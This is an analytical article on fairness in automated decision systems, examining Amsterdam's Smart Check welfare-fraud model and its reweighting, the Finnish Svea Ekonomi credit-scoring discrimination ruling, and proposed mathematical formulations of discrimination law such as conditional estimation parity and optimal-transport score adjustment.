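Suppose, using invented numbers, that an applicant's earlier benefits add 0.3 points, their assets subtract 0.1, a third registered address adds 0.2 and everything else cancels out. The sum is 0.4 and the score 0.60. The city flagged every application that scored above 0.56, so this one would go to the enforcement department. Without the third address, the sum would be 0.2 and the score 0.55, and the application would pass. An official could therefore tell the applicant that the third address pushed the score over the threshold. The curves do not show whether having three addresses is a good reason for suspicion, or whether it counts against one group more than another.

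The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using the outcomes as labels. According to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

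### The first model's errors

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications that residents had made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. On this "pre-pilot" data, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

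Lighthouse Reports also published a fuller set of figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows below follow from the others.

| Original model, before reweighting | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: flagged share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people in the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
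| False positive rate: flagged share of those not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Implied base rate: share worth investigating | about 60% | about 47% |
| Implied true positive rate: flagged share of those worth investigating | about 59% | about 44% |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that were in order, because both measures have the same numerator, the number of people wrongly flagged. The remaining share is the base rate. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68/43.88 is 40%, so the base rate is 60%. For Dutch applicants, 13.70/25.86 is 53%, so the base rate is 47%.

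Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the model would flag 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly, and 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. A flag is more likely to be correct if the applicant is not Dutch, so the model looks biased against Dutch people when judged by the false discovery rate. But it wrongly flags 177 of the about 400 non-Dutch applicants who did nothing to merit investigation, compared with 137 of the 530 such Dutch applicants, so it is heavily biased against non-Dutch people when judged by the false positive rate. Because the base rates are so far apart, no model that made any wrong flags could have equalised all four measures.

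Lighthouse Reports attributes these figures to the original model but does not name the dataset. They plausibly come from the pre-pilot data, because 17.68% is about 30% higher than 13.70%, the same gap that the newsroom reports for that data. But the base rates of 47% and 60% are much closer to that of the training cases than to that of a population in which caseworkers flagged 7%. In either case, the base rates measure how often investigators thought an application deserved attention, not how often applicants had made mistakes.

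### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations do harm, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too focused on the efficiency of the predictions and too little on the effect on vulnerable groups. The first model's figures make that choice easier to understand, since equalising false discovery rates would have meant treating Dutch applicants as the disadvantaged group.

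The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city needs only the size of each group and the results for the people it flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the applications it didn't flag were in order, and nobody investigates those thoroughly.

The weakness of the false positive share is that it measures the burden on a group, not the risk to an honest person. Suppose the city had cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants until their false positive share was 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, without losing any correct flags. The city would have met its objective, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their file would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one, and could fairly have complained. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would also have fallen to 28%,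 widening the gap with the Dutch rate of 39.6%.

### Reweighting the training data

The Smart Check team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they tried reweighting the cases. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for the other cases.

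A standard formula produces this pattern. It compares the number of cases in each combination of group and label with the number there would be if the label were equally common in both groups. Take 1,000 invented training cases, half of them from each group, with 500 worth investigating in total:

| | Cases | Cases if the label were equally common | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
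| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

The developers then retrain the model, multiplying its error on each case by that case's weight. A mistake about a Western applicant worth investigating now counts one and a half times as much as a mistake about a non-Western one. If non-Western applicants often have several registered addresses, the first model may have learned to add many points for having several addresses. After reweighting, the cases that led to this count for less, and the curve for addresses becomes flatter.

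The flatter curve applies to everyone, so two people with the same 15 features get the same score whatever their nationality. That would not be true if the city had set a separate cut-off for each group. The city uses nationality to calculate the weights and test the results, but doesn't need it to score an application.

Reweighting makes the labels equally common in both groups, whether or not the groups' true error rates are equal. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, this corrects for their bias. But those applicants may really have had errors in their files more often, for instance because they struggled with the forms. In that case, the new model learns from data that misrepresents the applicants. The city had no independent check on the labels, so it couldn't tell which was true.

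The repair worked on the measure the city had chosen. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost the same, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, concluded, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

However, reweighting substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so reducing bias by one definition can increase it by another. Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole and says it always happens, but better predictions can narrow several gaps at once. The first model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting increased the difference. The city had not noticed because its bias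 analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of a similar problem in a letter. De Zwart argued that reweighting might reduce bias against people with a migration background as a whole while the model still discriminated against women with a migration background, or against such women in particular postcodes. Each further combination contains fewer people, so bias against them is harder to detect.

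### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also missed its other aim, as investigations increased and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

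The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account in its own project summary. According to the summary, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the bias is compatible with this, because officials may measure a gap between groups and still be unsure whether the model discriminates. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The two accounts conflict on performance, and Lighthouse Reports' is better supported because it published the results that the city had calculated for it, whereas the city's summary contains no figures. Neither could rely on a side-by-side test, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

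In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would stop. De Koning and others on the project had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The council discussed the evaluation in the following months and agreed with the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024.

### Why the results reversed

The excess of investigations is easier to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases merit investigation will overestimate the chance of a problem among applicants who rarely have one. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of applicants merited investigation and applicants otherwise resembled the training cases, those odds would need to be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives about 0.1. The true chance of a problem would then be about 9%, and the city would have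 needed a cut-off of roughly 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance.

This calculation somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the caseworkers' 7% does not measure how many applications had something wrong with them, and the model did about as well as caseworkers in the pilot. But it is consistent with Lighthouse Reports' diagnosis that the threshold was too low. The newsroom thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the wrong flags in both groups, but would not necessarily have made their false positive shares equal.

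The training data contained only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered every new applicant. If caseworkers never suspected a certain kind of applicant, the data held no examples of them, honest or not. This was a more serious problem than the data's proportions because reweighting cannot make up for missing cases.

Subjective labels could also have distorted the tests. Investigators decide whether a flag was right, so if they are stricter with non-Dutch applicants, they will count fewer flags on those applicants as wrong, and the false positive share will look too low. That alone does not explain why the gap changed direction between two rounds of testing. Investigators may have judged differently once their findings had consequences, but the published evidence does not show whether they did.

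Chance may account for part of the gap between women and men. If the pilot covered 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the women's rate would be 22% higher. But the margin of error on that 2.2-point gap would be about three points, so the model might have had no bias. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would just exceed its margin of about four points. Testing eight characteristics also makes a false alarm more likely. With independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is about a third. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the pattern as a whole, because most of the gaps reversed. However, nationality and Western background overlap so much that they hardly count as separate results.

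Finally, the mix of people applying for welfare may have changed in the more than a year between the last pre-pilot application and the pilot. To separate this change from the effect of reweighting, the city could compare the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for both versions, but says the drop in performance is hard to explain and the reversal of the bias even harder. The comparison would still be incomplete, because the city fully investigated only applications that staff or the model in use had flagged.

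The pilot does not refute reweighting in general. The method balanced the training data as intended, but balance on past cases does not guarantee balance on new ones. A city with outcomes from a random sample of applicants could have tested before the pilot whether the good result on past applications was likely to hold for future ones. Most other welfare departments would start with the same limitation as Amsterdam, because they too have records only of people they already suspected. Dutch guidance on risk profiling, issued after the pilot in 2025, requires organisations to compare a profile with random checks, whereas Amsterdam had compared Smart Check with its caseworkers.

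### The caseworkers' own errors

The team ran the same bias test on the existing process, which gave the city evidence that cities rarely have. Caseworkers were biased too, and were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch people. The first model was biased in the opposite direction on both counts, so it had not simply copied the caseworkers it would replace. In the pilot, the reweighted model was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers.

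By stopping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model and no longer works for the city, calls that "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

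While the pilot was under evaluation, Amsterdam's mayor and aldermen replied to a report by the local audit office. In the *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (10 October 2023), they agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and added that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias.

One reasonable reply to Chen is that a caseworker's prejudice affects only that caseworker's files, and a colleague may judge differently, whereas a model applies the same error to every applicant. Software also makes a flag seem objective, which is why the city trained its staff not to trust the model's output too readily. These are reasons to be more careful with software, but they do not excuse a failure to examine caseworkers' decisions as well.

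In a later letter drafted for the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the City of Amsterdam admits that it cannot prevent bias in its staff because everyone has some. The city relies on a second employee to check each decision. It also announces a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. The random checks would also provide outcomes for people whom nobody suspected, which Smart Check's developers lacked.

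Complaints are a poor substitute because an applicant can tell when an official is rude, but not that the official investigates women more often than men. According to the same letter, there were 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how staff treated people, but only four since 2020 whose description contains the word "discrimination".

### Welfare clients, investigators and the decision to stop

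The Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, formally represented the people whom Smart Check would score. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and answered its members' questions. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to risk factors such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory, and to the use of personal data on every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also thought the plan had too little transparency and democratic control.

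The city removed age and other variables in response to the first objection, but it did not accept the conclusion. The data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, and development continued without the Participation Council. De Koning thought the council as a whole would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

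The council's arguments were not mainly emotional. Its point about the 3% concerned proportionality, which a model with perfectly equal error rates would not address. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said the council had distrusted the plan from the start, partly because it might discriminate, and had always said that the existing process discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that recipients faced. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that software would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls".

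More safeguards may not persuade people with these objections. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as an example, reports research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

Bodaar, who had seen welfare policy as a social worker and then as a fraud investigator, described the system as "held together by rubber bands and staples" and hoped that Smart Check would limit investigations to people who really needed checking. A year and a half after the pilot, Bodaar thought it had perhaps been unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated systems, and answered "Niente, zero, nada" when asked about using AI to evaluate welfare applications again.

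The city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month in which the city had originally planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials should have been asking the council instead of just informing it. The city later estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and some colleagues wondered what else the money could have paid for, such as more personal contact with residents.

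In November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project, arguing that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that officials had not shown enough benefit to justify it. Groot Wassink gave a narrower reason, that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. The alderman later said it would have been very difficult to defend a pilot with "enormous bias". Taken literally, the demand for certainty would rule out any selection method, including the one the city went back to. The pilot's poor performance is a stronger reason to end the project, because a model that increases investigations without finding more problems has no benefit to weigh against the risk.

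### Testing a model without seeing the data

Outsiders know these details because Amsterdam was unusually open with Lighthouse Reports, which asked for documents, code and data in January 2023. Lighthouse Reports expected the kind of resistance that had delayed it by more than a year elsewhere, but the city released its code and documentation at once and later shared several versions of the model. At that point, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials were confident that they had built a fair system.

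Auditors needed more than the model itself, because its errors only appear when its scores are compared with what investigators found. The GDPR barred the city from sharing records of individual applicants, so the newsroom wrote the test code, city staff ran it on the real data, and the city sent back only totals. These were confusion matrices for eight characteristics: sex, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. They covered the training and test data, the pre-pilot and the pilot, each with the model before and after reweighting, for 48 comparisons in total. Lighthouse Reports published the results with its code, so anyone can recalculate the gaps or apply a fairness measure that the city had rejected. The parenthood figures revealed a bias that the city's own documents did not mention.

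The newsroom had to trust the numbers city staff returned because it had no access to the records to check them. Staff could have sent wrong or even invented figures, but the newsroom saw no sign of this, and its results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. The city also could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results the same in substance.

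Totals also limit what an auditor can check afterwards. Separate matrices for women and for non-Dutch applicants do not show how the model treated non-Dutch women, the kind of group de Zwart was worried about. To find this out, the newsroom would have had to request another test, and the city would have had to agree to run it.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that such remote access could become a template for auditing public algorithms without breaching privacy law. However, Amsterdam took part voluntarily, and a city that wanted to hide problems could refuse to run the code. A regulator with the power to demand access would not need the city's consent and could inspect the individual records itself.

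## The Finnish credit ruling and two ways to write discrimination law as a formula

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down, although he had no payment defaults on record. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In decision 216/2017, issued in March 2018, the Tribunal found that the lender's scoring system discriminated. Kirsi Pimiä, then the Ombudsman, called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

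The Tribunal gave its view of each variable in the system, so the case is a useful test for two proposals that express discrimination law mathematically, one by measuring a model's errors and the other by adjusting its scores.

### Points for other people's debts

When the man asked for reasons, the company first answered that it did not have to give any. AlgorithmWatch, a group that researches automated decisions, reports in *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* that the company then said a scoring service had combined data from various databases without considering his own creditworthiness, so the result could differ significantly from his real situation. The company agreed that this might seem unfair.

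The lender found nothing against him in its own records or the national file of payment defaults, so the decision rested on his score. The scoring system gave applicants points for their sex, age, first language and place of residence, based on the percentage of people in each group who had bad credit records. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The lender did not ask about the applicant's income or other finances.

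Suppose, with invented figures, that 8% of men and 5% of women have a bad credit record. A man with a steady job and no debts would then get fewer points than a woman with the same age, language and address but no income. In the real case, the applicant would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

Svea Ekonomi, the lender, based its defence on section 11 of the Finnish Non-Discrimination Act, under which different treatment is not discrimination if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. It said it was fulfilling lenders' legal duty to assess creditworthiness. It also gave economic reasons. The credit was tied to a single online purchase, which makes detailed enquiries difficult or even impossible, as Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*.

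The company's country manager, Pasi Väre, told the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset that lending always involves an overall assessment, that other lenders commonly use similar scoring, and that nobody else can decide to whom the company lends. The first claim is hard to reconcile with what the company had told the applicant about his score.

The practical argument was the better one, since few lenders would examine payslips before giving credit for a load of timber. It justifies making the check quick, but not leaving out the person's finances. It has also become weaker since then, because the Finnish Ministry of Justice's *Act on the Positive Credit Register* (2022) provides for a national register of credit information. The register's stated purpose is to prevent over-indebtedness by making reliable information available.

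### What the Tribunal decided

The Tribunal accepted that lending is a for-profit business and that assessing creditworthiness is a legitimate aim, but it rejected the lender's method. It held that assessing creditworthiness requires looking at an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets, and that a lender may not decide based solely on a model built from "the behaviour and characteristics of others".

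It then went through the variables:

- **Sex.** The Tribunal ruled out sex as a factor in credit decisions without exception, as Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), summarises the ruling. EU law already barred insurers from letting sex affect individual premiums and benefits, following the Court of Justice's 2011 judgment in *Test-Achats*.
- **First language.** The Tribunal considered this particularly objectionable because it amounts in practice to segregation on ethnic lines. People whose first language was neither Finnish nor Swedish were also worse off.
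- **Place of residence.** The lender had produced no empirical evidence that general data about an area reveal anything about one resident's ability to repay. The Ombudsman had earlier warned, in another report by MTV Uutiset, that scoring by address could also lead to indirect discrimination by ethnic origin.
- **Age.** This might be acceptable, but mainly for young people with little credit history.

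Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination, meaning that the lender had openly used several protected characteristics together. A court that relied only on the EU's equality directives would have had fewer grounds to consider, because for goods and services they list neither age nor language. The Finnish Act lists both and ends with "other personal characteristics". The Court of Justice has also been reluctant to recognise combined discrimination. In *Parris* it found no discrimination on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation, because the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone.

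The Tribunal prohibited the practice, gave the lender six months to comply and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the lender disobeyed. Väre announced an appeal, but the lender never filed one, so the decision became final.

The ruling does not ban statistics. Pimiä said that a lender may ask for an applicant's sex, as long as such traits do not largely determine the decision. That is looser than FIN-FSA's account of the Tribunal's position, which rules out any influence of sex on the outcome. FIN-FSA reminded all banks in October 2020 that they may use statistical methods to complement adequate, verified information about a customer's income and finances. A bank is responsible for the result whether it uses its own method or a credit rating agency's. Svea Ekonomi would therefore be responsible whichever method produced the score, which AlgorithmWatch attributes to an outside provider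 and Sargeant and Magnusson attribute to the company's internal system.

### The Data Protection Ombudsman's findings

Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman also examined Svea Ekonomi. According to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), the inquiry began with one customer's complaint, and the Ombudsman also looked into the lender's notices to applicants on its own initiative. The customer was probably not the applicant in the credit ruling. GDPR Register, summarising a newspaper report, describes an 83-year-old man who had also wanted to buy building supplies on invoice, and reports that the company refused his request for an explanation because it considered its automated decisions a trade secret.

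The Data Protection Ombudsman found that the lender had an upper age limit for credit. Age alone is no evidence of a person's solvency or willingness to pay, so the limit did not fit the definition of credit information in Finnish law. The Ombudsman also classified the online service as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR. This was straightforward because the GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application, as Lindroos-Hovinheimo, a law professor at the University of Helsinki, notes. The Ombudsman accepted that the decision was necessary for a contract, one of the permitted grounds for automation, so the lender could keep its software. But the lender had to change how it assessed creditworthiness and tell the complainant how the system worked, what part the system had played in the decision and what the consequences were. It also had to rewrite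 its notices so that other applicants could understand the grounds for a decision.

Both authorities objected that the lender ignored the applicant's finances. The Tribunal compared the man with a woman or a Swedish speaker in his position. The Data Protection Ombudsman asked whether the data were suitable and whether the customer could understand the decision, which required no comparison. Their views on age are compatible, because an upper limit excludes older people whatever their record, while the Tribunal would let age fill a gap in a young person's history.

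The Tribunal's ban, backed by a fine, protected future applicants from the practice, while the data protection order gave applicants information that could help them notice a problem. Neither decision required the lender to measure or publish how often it refused people in each group. After the Tribunal's six months had run out, the Data Protection Ombudsman said that the lender had not considered the applicant's finances, but this may refer to an older decision, so it does not prove that the lender disobeyed.

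### Conditional estimation parity

Sargeant and Magnusson, researchers at Cambridge and Uppsala, wanted to help developers comply with UK discrimination law. They used the Finnish case as their test because no reported UK judgment dealt with a comparable system.

Their starting point is that a gap between two groups' predictions can have two causes. One group may really default more often, or the model may be wrong about one group by more than it is about the other. They imagine a true process that determines each applicant's chance of default from all the facts that really bear on repayment. Nobody ever observes this process directly. The estimation error for an applicant is

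error = predicted risk − true risk

Even a perfect model could only give someone a 10% risk of default, not predict whether that person will default. Sargeant and Magnusson treat that remaining uncertainty as a general risk for which the developer is not to blame, but they hold the developer legally responsible for estimation error.

Conditional estimation parity requires the average error to be the same for each protected group among people with the same legitimate features:

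E[error | group, legitimate features] = E[error | legitimate features]

Here E stands for an average, and the bar means "among people with". The distance between the two sides is the conditional estimation disparity, which developers should make as small as possible. A feature is legitimate if it would belong in the true process. In lending, income and existing debts are legitimate. Hair length isn't, because it plays no part in whether people repay, though it may be closely related to sex. A postcode can be legitimate when an insurer prices flood risk but illegitimate when a university selects students.

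Suppose Finnish and Swedish speakers with the same income, debts and type of job both default in 10% of cases. A model predicts 15% for the Finnish speakers and 8% for the Swedish speakers, so its average errors are +5 and −2 percentage points. If the groups are the same size, the overall average error is +1.5 points, each group is 3.5 points away from it, and the model fails the test.

If the true risks were 15% and 8%, the same predictions would contain no error and the model would pass. It would still fail conditional statistical parity, an older measure that requires equal predictions for people with the same legitimate features. A lender could satisfy that measure by predicting 11.5% for everyone, but would then understate the Finnish speakers' risk by 3.5 points and overstate the Swedish speakers' by as much. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that forcing equal predictions in this way could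 harm the people the law protects.

They conclude that the Finnish lender violated both measures. Its system gave points for language itself, so people with identical finances received different scores. Because the Tribunal held that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the language groups, the whole gap in their scores counts as estimation error. The lender had also used whatever data were available instead of looking for the data that would best predict repayment.

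The last criticism is the most useful, because a lender that chooses to ignore income cannot excuse a bad prediction as ordinary business risk. The rest of the finding depends on the Tribunal's judgment, since nobody had measured the true default risk of Finnish and Swedish speakers with equal finances. Sargeant and Magnusson write that courts can act as an "oracle", but the Tribunal's conclusion about language was mainly that ethnic segregation is unacceptable, which would hold even if the lender's statistics were correct.

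Men default more often than women, according to AlgorithmWatch, and some of that difference might remain between men and women with equal finances. A model that used sex to capture it could then satisfy conditional estimation parity, but the Tribunal prohibited the variable outright. Sargeant and Magnusson deal with this by leaving sex out of the true process because the law bans its use. The "true" process then describes which facts a lender may use rather than how people repay.

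They can answer this, because they also say that direct discrimination is unlawful even where groups really differ. In their view, a developer should first remove the variables that the law excludes, then build the most accurate model with the legitimate ones, and only then examine the remaining differences. If these are unjustified, the developer should add further legitimate features or not use the model. This order is sensible, but it means that the first step decides the Finnish case without the formula.

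The measure would have been more useful for the lender's next system. Nobody can see an individual's true risk, but a lender can count how many people default. If a new model predicts that 150 of 1,000 Finnish-speaking customers with similar finances will default and 100 do, it overestimates their risk by about five percentage points on average. The lender could calculate the same error for Swedish speakers and compare the two. But it would only have outcomes for people it had lent to, just as Amsterdam only had outcomes for people it had investigated.

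### Moving scores towards a common distribution

Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike (2020), in *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, propose adjusting a model's scores after it produces them. Their method moves each group's scores towards a common distribution, and a parameter called theta, between 0 and 1, controls how far. At 0 the scores stay as they are, and at 1 both groups have the same distribution, so any cut-off selects the same share of each, which is statistical parity.

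The method uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that looks for the way to turn one distribution into another with the least change, measured here by the squared distance that each score moves. Suppose Group A's five applicants score 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, and Group B's score 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20. Because the groups are equally large, the highest common score is the average of the two groups' highest scores, the second-highest is the average of their second-highest scores, and so on, which gives 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30. This distribution, called the barycentre, is the closest to the two groups overall.

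Each applicant then moves to the common score of the same rank. Moving Group A's top two from 80 to 70 and from 70 to 60 costs 100 + 100 = 200. Sending the first to 60 and leaving the second at 70 would cost 400. The cheapest solution therefore never changes the order within a group. The new score is

adjusted score = (1 − theta) × original score + theta × common score

With a cut-off of 60, the results are:

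| Theta | Group A | Group B | Accepted in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 | 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 | 3 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 75, 65, 55, 45, 35 | 65, 55, 45, 35, 25 | 2 and 1 |
| 1 | 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 | 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 | 2 and 2 |

At full adjustment, Group A's third applicant, who originally scored 60, is refused, and Group B's second, who scored 50, is accepted. Halfway, the impact ratio improves from 0.33 to 0.5, but only because Group A's third applicant is refused, and nobody in Group B gains. In this small example, the same happens at every setting between 0 and 1, because any adjustment pushes Group A's 60 below the cut-off, while Group B's 50 reaches it only at full adjustment. In larger groups the outcomes would change more gradually, which is one reason to take seriously the authors' condition that each group should have at least several hundred members.

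The method allows a different theta for each group. A lender could leave Group A's scores unchanged and adjust Group B's fully, and would then accept three applicants from Group A and two from Group B. Nobody would lose a loan, and the lender would accept one more borrower, with an original score of 50. This avoids the levelling down that the Court of Justice has rejected, but it adds some risk for the lender.

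Hacker and colleagues suggest a low theta where the scores are probably right and selection on merit is appropriate, and a higher theta where the scores may be biased or the decision concerns basic resources. They tested the method on artificial data and US law school admission test data, and found that theta directly determined the balance between equal outcomes for groups and similar treatment of similar individuals.

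Svea Ekonomi's score would have failed another of their conditions, that the original scores be a useful approximation of what the lender wants to know. If the lender had fully adjusted its scores for every combination of sex, language, age and residence, all applicants without payment defaults would have received roughly the same score, because nothing else distinguished them. The scores would have achieved parity but given the lender no information about those applicants' ability to repay. Hacker and colleagues agree that a developer with unreliable scores must change the scoring procedure.

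Whether the two proposals agree depends on whether the original scores were accurate. If biased data had raised Group A's scores by 10 points and lowered Group B's by 10, full adjustment would remove the error, and conditional estimation parity would support it. If the original scores were right, the same adjustment would introduce an error of −10 points in Group A and +10 in Group B. Hacker and colleagues may still defend it on grounds of equality, for example when people need access to housing, but not on grounds of accuracy.

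### Is adjusting scores by group direct discrimination?

The third applicant in Group A has an obvious complaint, because a person in Group B with the same original score of 60 gets 70 after full adjustment and receives the loan. The results differ only because of group membership, which on its face is direct discrimination.

UK law offers little room for a defence. Sargeant and Magnusson cite a Supreme Court case in which Lord Phillips accepted that preferring a minority group might sometimes be justified, but held that it would still be discrimination against everyone else. Lady Hale added that good motives are no defence. However, UK law does not forbid developers to know or use a protected characteristic. A developer who includes one in a model may escape liability if doing so makes the model more accurate and treats nobody less favourably. Statute also provides exceptions, including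 one that lets financial services firms use age to price risk.

EU law permits positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group, but does not require it. Weerts and colleagues liken group-specific cut-offs to hiring quotas and say such techniques are difficult to use lawfully. In the quota case *Marschall*, the Court of Justice required an objective assessment of each candidate that could override the preference. A formula that automatically adjusts scores by group looks much more like a rigid quota, which the Court does not accept.

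Hacker and colleagues' answer depends on what caused the original gap. If biased training produced it, using the unadjusted scores would itself be unjustified discrimination. The law must therefore let an employer or lender correct the scores, because rules on positive action that prevented this would force it to discriminate unlawfully. The legality of the adjustment is more doubtful if the groups really differ and the original result would have been lawful, because the adjustment then goes beyond what the law requires.

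The timing of a preference may also matter. In *Badeck*, which concerned selection for training and job interviews, the Court was more lenient towards preferences that came before a first ranking of the candidates. This suggests that changing the training data or the model is easier to defend than changing finished scores. Reweighting, which Amsterdam used, also means that the organisation does not need to know an applicant's group when it makes the decision. Hacker and colleagues doubt that the distinction between earlier and later changes makes sense, since a change to the scores has an exactly defined effect, while a change to the training data can overshoot and harm the other group more.

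They propose an attenuated *Marschall* standard, under which organisations could adjust scores at any stage if a person reviews the cases with special legal significance, such as a single parent in particular hardship whom the adjustment has pushed down. This would make the method practical for thousands of applicants, but it is a proposal, not the Court's rule. It also depends on someone recognising the special cases, which a lender that collects as little information as Svea Ekonomi did could not do.

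Section 9 of Finland's Non-Discrimination Act (English translation on Finlex) permits proportionate different treatment that promotes real equality or removes disadvantages resulting from discrimination. A lender might rely on this to correct scores by language if it could show that its data understated one group's ability to pay. Sex discrimination is banned by a separate Finnish law, according to section 3 of the Act. If the Tribunal really excluded every use of sex in a credit decision, it also excluded raising men's scores to offset the points the old system deducted. Removing the deduction is safer than offsetting it.

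The Court's positive action cases also concerned jobs, and a lender could argue that loans are different because it can approve more of them without refusing someone else. That argument works only if the lender raises one group's scores and leaves the other's alone. If it lowers anyone's score because of their group, that person has the same complaint as Group A's third applicant.

### Can a formula stand for the law?

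Weerts and colleagues raise a broader objection that applies to measures as well as adjustments. They argue that legal compliance cannot be translated into a single threshold or fairness metric, because judges decide in context which people are comparable and which differences matter. A developer has to decide both before calculating anything.

The EU cases on headscarves at work illustrate the first difficulty. If a court compares religious with non-religious employees, a ban on religious clothing does not disadvantage all religious employees and seems not to discriminate directly. If it compares employees whose religion requires such clothing with everyone else, the ban harms only the first group. The formula for conditional estimation parity includes a symbol for the group but no way to choose between these two definitions.

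The case *YS v NK*, about a cut to certain large pensions that affected more men than women, shows the second difficulty. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought that the cut affected more men mostly because men earned more and held more senior positions. He also thought that the justification could be less demanding because the cut did not worsen the inequality between the sexes. Conditional estimation disparity is an absolute value, so a gap of 3.5 points counts the same whichever group it harms. The Finnish Tribunal was closer to this symmetrical view, since it protected a man who spoke the majority language. Pimiä commented that anybody can suffer discrimination.

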